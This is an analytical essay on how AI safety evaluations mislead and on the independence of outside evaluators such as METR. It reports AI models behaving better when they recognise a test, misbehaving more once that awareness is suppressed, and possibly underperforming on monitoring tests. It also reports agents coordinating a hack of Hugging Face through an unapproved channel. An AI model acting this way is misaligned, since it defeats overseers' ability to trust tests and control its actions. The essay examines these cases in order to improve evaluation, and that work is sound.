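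The cost objection is weak against the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because they cover only frontier developers. It would be stronger if large customers began demanding the same certificate from every AI supplier.

The blogger is right that evaluators benefit when people believe deep access is necessary. But even an old problem can be invisible from outside, like the monitoring flaw METR found during its pilot at Anthropic.

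## Do benchmark scores predict what happens after release?

The danger of false assurance depends on how often a model does well on a safety test and then causes harm. The most direct way to find out would be to check, across many models, whether scores from before release are related to the amount of harm each model caused afterwards.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that scores on the HELM Safety benchmark kept improving in 2025, but that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents that year, up from 233 in 2024.

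These totals don't show that the benchmarks failed. If AI use tripled from 2024 to 2025 (an illustrative figure), incidents per use fell by almost half. The count also depends on how incidents are found. The database relies on human editors and leans towards English-language news, while an OECD monitor that automatically collects news reports in several languages found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

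A proper test would need the number of incidents for each model version, divided by how much people used it. Stanford HAI warns that the data are scarce and lack detail, and it does not match particular models' scores with their incidents. Almost all leading developers publish capability scores, but few publish many results on safety or fairness. If the developers with the worst results are the least likely to publish them, even a careful study of published scores could give the wrong answer. Much of the useful evidence is therefore indirect and concerns how a good score can mislead.

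### Safety tests that measure general ability

Some safety benchmarks may mostly measure how capable a model is. If a test ranks models in nearly the same order as a mathematics exam does, a developer can raise its "safety" score by training a bigger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. They measured the overlap as follows:

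1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, and they used it as each model's capability score.
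3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is identical, zero if there is no relationship, and −100% if one order is the reverse of the other.

The results varied widely.

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
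| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
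| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

ETHICS scores correlate with general ability about as strongly as SAT math scores correlate with ACT math scores. The SAT and ACT are American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, and the correlation between their math sections is 81.5%.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because ETHICS tests whether a model knows that an action is wrong, while the sycophancy test examines what the model does. More capable models did better on ETHICS but worse on the sycophancy test. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because their intuitions about which tests would overlap with ability were often unreliable.

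A company can mislead people with a legitimate benchmark by citing the wrong part of it. BBQ tests for bias with ambiguous questions and includes clear ones as a point of comparison. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had cited better performance on the clear questions as a safety result. Readers of a BBQ score therefore need to know which kind of question it covers.

A test can correlate highly with ability and still be relevant to harm. A model that knows more medicine will probably give patients fewer wrong answers. But the same knowledge could make it more useful to someone who wants to hurt people, so a rising score might go with fewer accidents and more dangerous misuse. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also correlate poorly with ability.

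The models in the study also varied widely, from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. Correlations tend to shrink when models are more alike, so the figures may overstate the problem for a buyer choosing between two current frontier models. UK AISI's 2026 analysis of 192 models is a little more encouraging. One of its three factors was how strictly a model refuses, which is probably not just another measure of ability. Another was truthfulness, which Ren and colleagues found overlaps heavily with ability.

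Buyers also have trouble comparing the top models because their scores have bunched together. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and that the benchmark may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate them. A small gap could still be important, since a model at 0.90 falls five times as far short of 1 as a model at 0.98. But the score is an average over several quite different tests, including one that penalises excessive refusals, so the shortfall may not correspond to any particular danger.

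### Ordinary requests and deliberate attacks

Tests that use only plain requests can miss large differences between models, such as those FAR.AI found when it attacked four models in July 2026.

Stanford HAI reports that most systems scored Good or Very Good on AILuminate under ordinary conditions, but some fell by at least a full grade under jailbreak attempts. The automated evaluator's errors may account for part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

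The jailbreak results are anonymous, so buyers can't check whether the products with the best published grades also resist attacks best. Buyers could still use the ordinary scores to choose between systems if every system got worse by the same amount under attack.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. System A answers 1% of plain hazardous requests unsafely, and 40% of those that come with a jailbreak. System B's figures are 2% and 10%. Let *a* be the share of hazardous requests that use a jailbreak. The overall rates of unsafe answers are then

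A: (1 − *a*) × 1% + *a* × 40%

B: (1 − *a*) × 2% + *a* × 10%

A has the lower rate only if *a* is below 1/31, or about 3%. A company whose chatbot serves only its own staff might reasonably choose A. For a public chatbot, B is probably safer, although A would score better on a test of plain requests. People who take the trouble to use a jailbreak may also want more dangerous information, which would strengthen the case for B.

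### Publishing the best of many attempts

Even a test that measures the right thing can give an inflated result if a company runs it repeatedly and publishes only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues documented this on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They combined data on about two million votes and found that the site let a few developers test unreleased variants privately, without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

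Suppose that all 27 variants were equally good, and that their scores differed only because of chance variation in who voted and what they asked. If the scores follow a bell curve, let *F* be the share of the curve that lies below a given score. The chance that all 27 variants land below that score is

*F*²⁷

If *F* is the probability that a single variant falls below a given score, the best of 27 has an even chance of beating that score when *F*²⁷ = 0.5, or *F* ≈ 0.975. On a bell curve, that score is almost two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average. On average, the best of 27 scores is about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The company would gain all of that from luck, since no variant was better than the others.

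Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best-scoring of 27 identical copies would gain a little over 20 points by luck. That advantage is small, since a model with a true lead of 20 points would win only about 53% of its contests, but it is enough to pass several competitors on a crowded leaderboard.

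Real variants differ, so the gain from choosing among them can be larger and is only partly luck. Two versions of another model, both strong in internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but the paper's figures for them are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

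Singh and colleagues found that the Arena did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard was the one the developer offered to customers, so users may not get the version that voters liked.

Developers can also train on the prompts that visitors type into the Arena. A developer can collect the prompt whenever its model takes part in a contest, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, which is fairly strong evidence that the models had learned the test and had not become much better in general.

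Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They began the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show visitors a Cohere model less often than rival models. This is a reason to read their account of the Arena's policies carefully, but it doesn't change the fact that choosing the best of many scores inflates the result.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws the broader conclusion from the study that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well the model performs over long tasks with real consequences. The data on private testing don't establish this by themselves, but it is plausible because a visitor who votes after reading two answers has little chance to find out whether either would have worked.

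A safety benchmark would have the same weakness as Chatbot Arena, which doesn't measure safety, if a developer could submit many versions and publish only the best result. In the earlier AILuminate example, a chatbot with 130 violating answers would earn Good. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 11, so the best of 27 equally safe versions would have about 107 violations and earn Very Good. Keeping the prompts secret would make it harder to train for the test but would not remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues recommend two rules for the Arena that would also suit a safety benchmark: publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

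### When the model behaves differently outside the test

Even an accurate score can be a poor guide if the model behaves differently after release. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes it is probably being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the purpose of alignment tests from their transcripts.

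Newer models say more often that they suspect they are being tested. The online post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for its predecessors. When Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated that Apollo doubted its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but at 96% there are very few cases in which evaluators could be confident that the model was behaving naturally.

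A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signal that Sonnet 4.5 used to tell a test from a conversation. The model then voiced suspicion in 0 to 40% of cases, down from about 80%, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. Side effects of changing the model's internals may explain some of the increase, but the result suggests that the original score of zero made the model look better behaved than it was.

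This could badly distort a test, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations that it doesn't treat as a test, and never in those that it does. If it never treats the situation as a test, it has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 test cases without misbehaving (0.95¹⁰⁰). If it treats the situation as a test 96% of the time, its overall rate of misbehaviour falls to 0.2%, and its chance of a perfect result rises to 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰). A real model's behaviour would not change so completely, but an evaluator would see much the same result for this model as for one that behaves well in either case.

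Tests are less likely to predict a model's behavior after release if the model is more suspicious in tests than in ordinary use. A model that always thought it was being watched might behave well everywhere. The Longterm Wiki reports that in December 2025 OpenAI ran tests based on real use of its products and found test-awareness rates "far lower" than in its tests before deployment. This suggests that evaluators could make models less suspicious by building tests from real conversations, if companies and privacy rules allow it.

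Counting how often a model mentions a test may also underestimate the problem. *where we are on evaluation awareness* says that researchers who examined the internals of an earlier Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats pre-release audits as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring during use and investigation of incidents. Those later checks matter more as test results become harder to trust.

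### Different safeguards in the test and the product

A test can also use a version of the product that most customers don't have. For example, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

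Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This is a reasonable objection, since voters are more likely to use the website or app. The nonprofit replied that it had gotten comparable results on the web interface. If so, the choice of interface explains little of Claude's poor result. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

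Voters could not have foreseen these mistakes from a good AILuminate grade, which measures how well a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. The graders check for a disclaimer, not accuracy, so a chatbot could give someone the wrong registration deadline, recommend checking with an official, and pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a better grade than GPT-4o in the 2024 results, but Claude did much worse than ChatGPT on voting two years later. The products had changed a great deal by then, so the reversal doesn't prove that the grades were wrong.

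The voting test is a better guide to this harm because its questions resemble what voters ask and the errors it counts are themselves the harm. Such a narrow test can't replace a general safety benchmark, but a company that uses a chatbot for a specific task would probably learn more from a test of that task.

### Using a score as a limit

Some developers now want to use a score to decide when AI development should pause. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures to start the process.

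A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, also known as log-perplexity, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e*ᴸ, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, its loss *L* is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

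*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 and says developers may not be testing for them yet. Pachocki also expects current alignment auditing methods to get worse and models to become more aware of being evaluated. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measures, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

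Perplexity has some advantages over the benchmarks discussed above. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also measure it before they train the model to act as an assistant, long before customers use it. It isn't presented as a measure of safety, so it avoids the confusion that Ren and colleagues criticised. The proposal assumes only that greater ability brings dangers people don't yet know how to manage.

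Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that didn't.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but argued that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

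One problem with a limit on loss is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well, and this can greatly increase its abilities. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

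Kaplan also argues that companies could easily manipulate the figure, because some changes to training make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss could stay high enough to be permitted. A measure that researchers trust when nothing depends on it may become much less reliable once a company has to stop work because of it.

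A limit on pretraining could encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises), and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, the limit could slow development but make each new model riskier.

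Another, more basic problem is that token size varies between models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.70. If the other divides it into 1,250, its average is 0.56, and it appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using the same passages, but they would have to agree on the passages and keep them out of their training data.

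Pachocki acknowledges that comparing companies is difficult and that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and would accept it as one part of a larger system. They consider it harder to manipulate than a rule requiring a company to write a convincing safety argument, because it at least involves a definite number.

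Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to measure. A model that detected a test of its ability to evade monitoring might also deliberately do badly on it.

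## Do outside evaluators see enough, and are they independent?

To check most of Kaplan's measures, outsiders would need access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, and the company decides whether to grant it. So even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can depend on its goodwill for access.

The best evidence on how dependence affects auditors comes from polluting factories in India, where researchers changed the auditors' incentives and measured what happened.

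### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state with a lot of heavy industry, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute badly. Each plant hired and paid its own certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, despite rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The price was often lower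 than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably didn't take them. The regulator barely reviewed the reports. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up, but lost.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They used all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two heavily polluted regions, and randomly chose half the plants in each region for four changes:

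- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the experimenters had picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool. It covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
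- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the re-checks.

The remaining plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants too, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the true pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%, which leaves about 6%. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, with most of the cuts made by the dirtiest plants.

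Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

A fairly small number of re-checks could make a difference. For example, if an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the agency has an 89% chance of re-checking at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

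Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators probably have the same incentive to please whoever hires them. Anthropic invited METR, OpenAI selected the four organisations in its programme, and either company could choose different evaluators next year. Plants in Gujarat didn't need contracts that paid for a good result because they could hire a different auditor, so banning fees that depend on the findings would have done little to fix the old system there.

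Regularly changing evaluators may not help much either. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, two of which it lists as predating last summer's incidents. A rotation rule like Gujarat's would eventually make Anthropic switch evaluators, but auditors there filed false reports despite the rule.

Re-checks would be harder to apply to AI. Two competent teams that sample the same waste pipe should get similar readings, but researchers have no settled way to measure the risk that AI escapes human control. Cotra notes that even good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about the risk, and if their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might learn to give the conventional answer. Re-checks would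 work better for plain facts, such as whether a company ran a test before release or copied the results correctly into its report.

The Gujarat auditors could also see what they needed to. Their main problem was dishonesty, and the new system gave them reasons to be honest. An honest AI evaluator may still write a misleading report if the company hasn't shown them the relevant model or logs. Random assignment and central funding would not solve this unless the company also had to give the assigned evaluator access to its systems.

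Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports, and the regulator often penalised plants when it had evidence of violations. The experiment is strong evidence that independence makes auditors more truthful, but weaker evidence that truthful AI evaluations would reduce harm, because that also depends on whether somebody with the power to penalise a developer receives and uses the results.

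Financial auditing has not clearly solved the problem either. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate audits.

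### The evaluators' minimum conditions

AI evaluators have proposed their own safeguards. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others work for METR, Transluce and FAR.AI, so some of the signatories were setting terms for work their own organisations might do. They listed five minimum conditions:

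1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. They should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings.
2. Each developer should use several evaluators with different expertise. The evaluators should be free to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees.
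3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to talk to the board without a filter. A developer could redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on even after a harsh report.
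5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. This includes systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Of the signatories' proposals, secure funding is the closest to Gujarat's central pool, although they do not say who would pay for it or run it. They would still let a developer choose its evaluators. Using several at once would reduce the effect of that choice, since the developer would have to find more than one friendly organisation, but it could still avoid the harshest critics.

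The permission to redact intellectual property could also become very broad, because almost any detail of how a frontier developer trains its models could be valuable to a competitor. The signatories try to narrow it with the word "critical" and a time limit, but at present the company usually decides which interests are critical.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out terms for independent evaluations. This should help evaluators with little bargaining power, because they can point to it when a company offers worse terms. The signatories cite it as an example of how such conditions could become the norm, and note early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They add that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective.

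### The terms of four engagements

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms vary in practice. In March, one METR employee tested part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report on the test (METR 2026). In August, METR published its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

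On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| Engagement | Access | Duration | Veto or redaction rights | What the company removed | Payment |
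| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, March | Some internal monitoring and security systems | Three weeks, one person | Full report was not for publication | Some METR staff received a redacted version; METR published more findings in May | No fee |
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI, August | Work at OpenAI's offices on the models' behaviour | Six days in total, three people | OpenAI could redact | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it | No fee |
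| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | Nothing | No fee |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews | About 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | No fee |

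METR relies on donations and does not accept compensation for its work, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat. But METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it free use of their models. A developer could still make METR's work much harder by withdrawing that free access.

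None of the four engagements fully meets the Forum's conditions, but three began before the Forum published those conditions, and the fourth used terms from the same period. The August inquiry was also shorter than the most basic audit Brundage and colleagues describe, which would take at least a few weeks.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. They wanted to understand independently how OpenAI's agents had used a shared message board, which OpenAI had not approved, to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face.

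The case for outside access was unusually strong. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Outsiders could not have studied it through a public product. METR had only six days of access, but noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* observes that all previous accounts had come from the parties involved and that METR's included figures the others lacked.

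The inquiry was still narrow because it covered only the models' behaviour. OpenAI itself investigated why its safeguards had failed, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the key findings. By comparison, an air-accident investigator would normally examine the airline's decisions as well as the aircraft, and wouldn't need an invitation from the airline. The investigators' assurance about redactions lets readers know that OpenAI did not quietly remove an important finding, but it doesn't cover anything the investigators never had time to look for.

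### Harsh reviews under weak terms

Of the four reviews, Anthropic had the most formal control over the one from 20 October, because it could have stopped METR from publishing it. METR still called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, so formal rights alone did not determine how critical the review was. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments on the draft, but they report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions during its review.

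METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because its safeguards or training were good. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public risk report suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A reviewer who had only the public report would probably have overrated the safeguards.

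The veto can still do harm, even though Anthropic showed restraint in this case. Evaluators who know a company can block a report may soften it in advance. Readers also see only the reviews a company allows, so they can't judge a veto by how reasonable those reviews are.

METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

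METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the original. Publishing both is a good way to stop a company from hiding criticism by correcting its report before the public sees the review.

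In May, October and November, METR criticised or disputed part of Anthropic's argument but agreed each time that the catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic may have been right. METR's independence would face a harder test if, just before a launch worth billions of dollars to Anthropic, it concluded that the model was too dangerous to use, but none of these reviews required it to do that.

### What deeper access revealed

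METR had much more information for its 5 November assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. One of the most useful facts was the date when most employees could start using a particular model, because outsiders who follow only public launches can miss months in which a model is already helping to build its successor.

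METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it believed privately. Anthropic's public August report described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

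Anthropic's public statement made a borderline case sound clear, though the statement was not exactly false. An auditor who couldn't see the private estimate could have confirmed that the statement was consistent with the published evidence and missed the problem.

METR neither requested nor received permission to test the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own measurements of them. Even a basic audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale would include some direct testing. But METR had far more access to internal training measurements and research staff than most outside testers get.

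### Why the redactions matter

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main benchmark analysis, the speed-up was about 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

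A speedup of 1.1 would make research only slightly faster than before, while 2.9 would let Anthropic make almost three years of its earlier progress in one year. The benchmarks don't rule out either figure, so METR relied partly on other evidence, including some that the public can't see, to judge that the speedup was probably around 2.

Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". However, METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know where the gaps are, which is better than receiving a report with the same material removed without notice.

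Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

This argument is serious, since a report on the dangers of rapid AI progress would defeat its own purpose if other companies could use it to speed up. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, which would want to protect the same information even if disclosing it had no effect on safety. Chan and Huamani note that the company was preparing to go public later that month, in what could be the largest stock offering ever. This gave it another reason to care what investors and competitors read.

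The Forum's conditions might have permitted these redactions if Anthropic could show that critical intellectual property was at stake. The time limit would then matter, because details of how Anthropic sped up its research in October 2026 would probably be much less useful to a rival in late 2027, while researchers could still use them to check METR's reasoning.

A second evaluator could also read the unredacted assessment and publish a short opinion on whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. This would add a re-check like the one in Gujarat without revealing secrets to competitors. It would work best if someone other than Anthropic or METR chose the second evaluator.

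In these two cases, the evaluators with more access could publish less of their evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues read a single document and published their review without redactions, while the team that spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data had to leave out most of its best evidence. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is likely to continue because evaluators with deeper access see more valuable secrets.

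### Anthropic's new terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for METR's embedded team. It gave six METR employees company hardware, workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review before the announcement, which explains why it was subject to a veto even though it appeared five days afterwards.

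Giving up the veto is a significant concession, because Anthropic can no longer suppress an unfavourable verdict. But EconoTimes reports that it can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic could therefore let METR publish the conclusion that a safeguard is inadequate while removing the details other experts would need to check that conclusion. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, as well as access. Redactions make tests particularly hard for others to repeat.

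### How the relationship affects the writing

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of a pilot with four developers, METR was unusually frank in acknowledging that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced several decisions.

METR gave participants a "silent exit option" to withdraw without publicity. It set a relatively high bar for contesting the redactions they requested, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It did not ask companies to approve the final text, but sent them a draft as notice a week before publication. METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information, and it stands by its claims.

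Each decision is defensible by itself. Companies might not have joined a first pilot that they couldn't leave, and a careful author should remove a weak claim. It is harder to tell whether METR would have been as quick to remove a weak claim that flattered a company. If it was stricter with criticism than with praise, the report could be too favourable even if every sentence in it was true.

Letting companies leave unannounced has a similar effect. If the company with the worst safeguards leaves this way, readers will judge the industry by the companies that stayed. Avoiding comparisons also spares the weakest participant some embarrassment, one of the few penalties a voluntary evaluation can impose.

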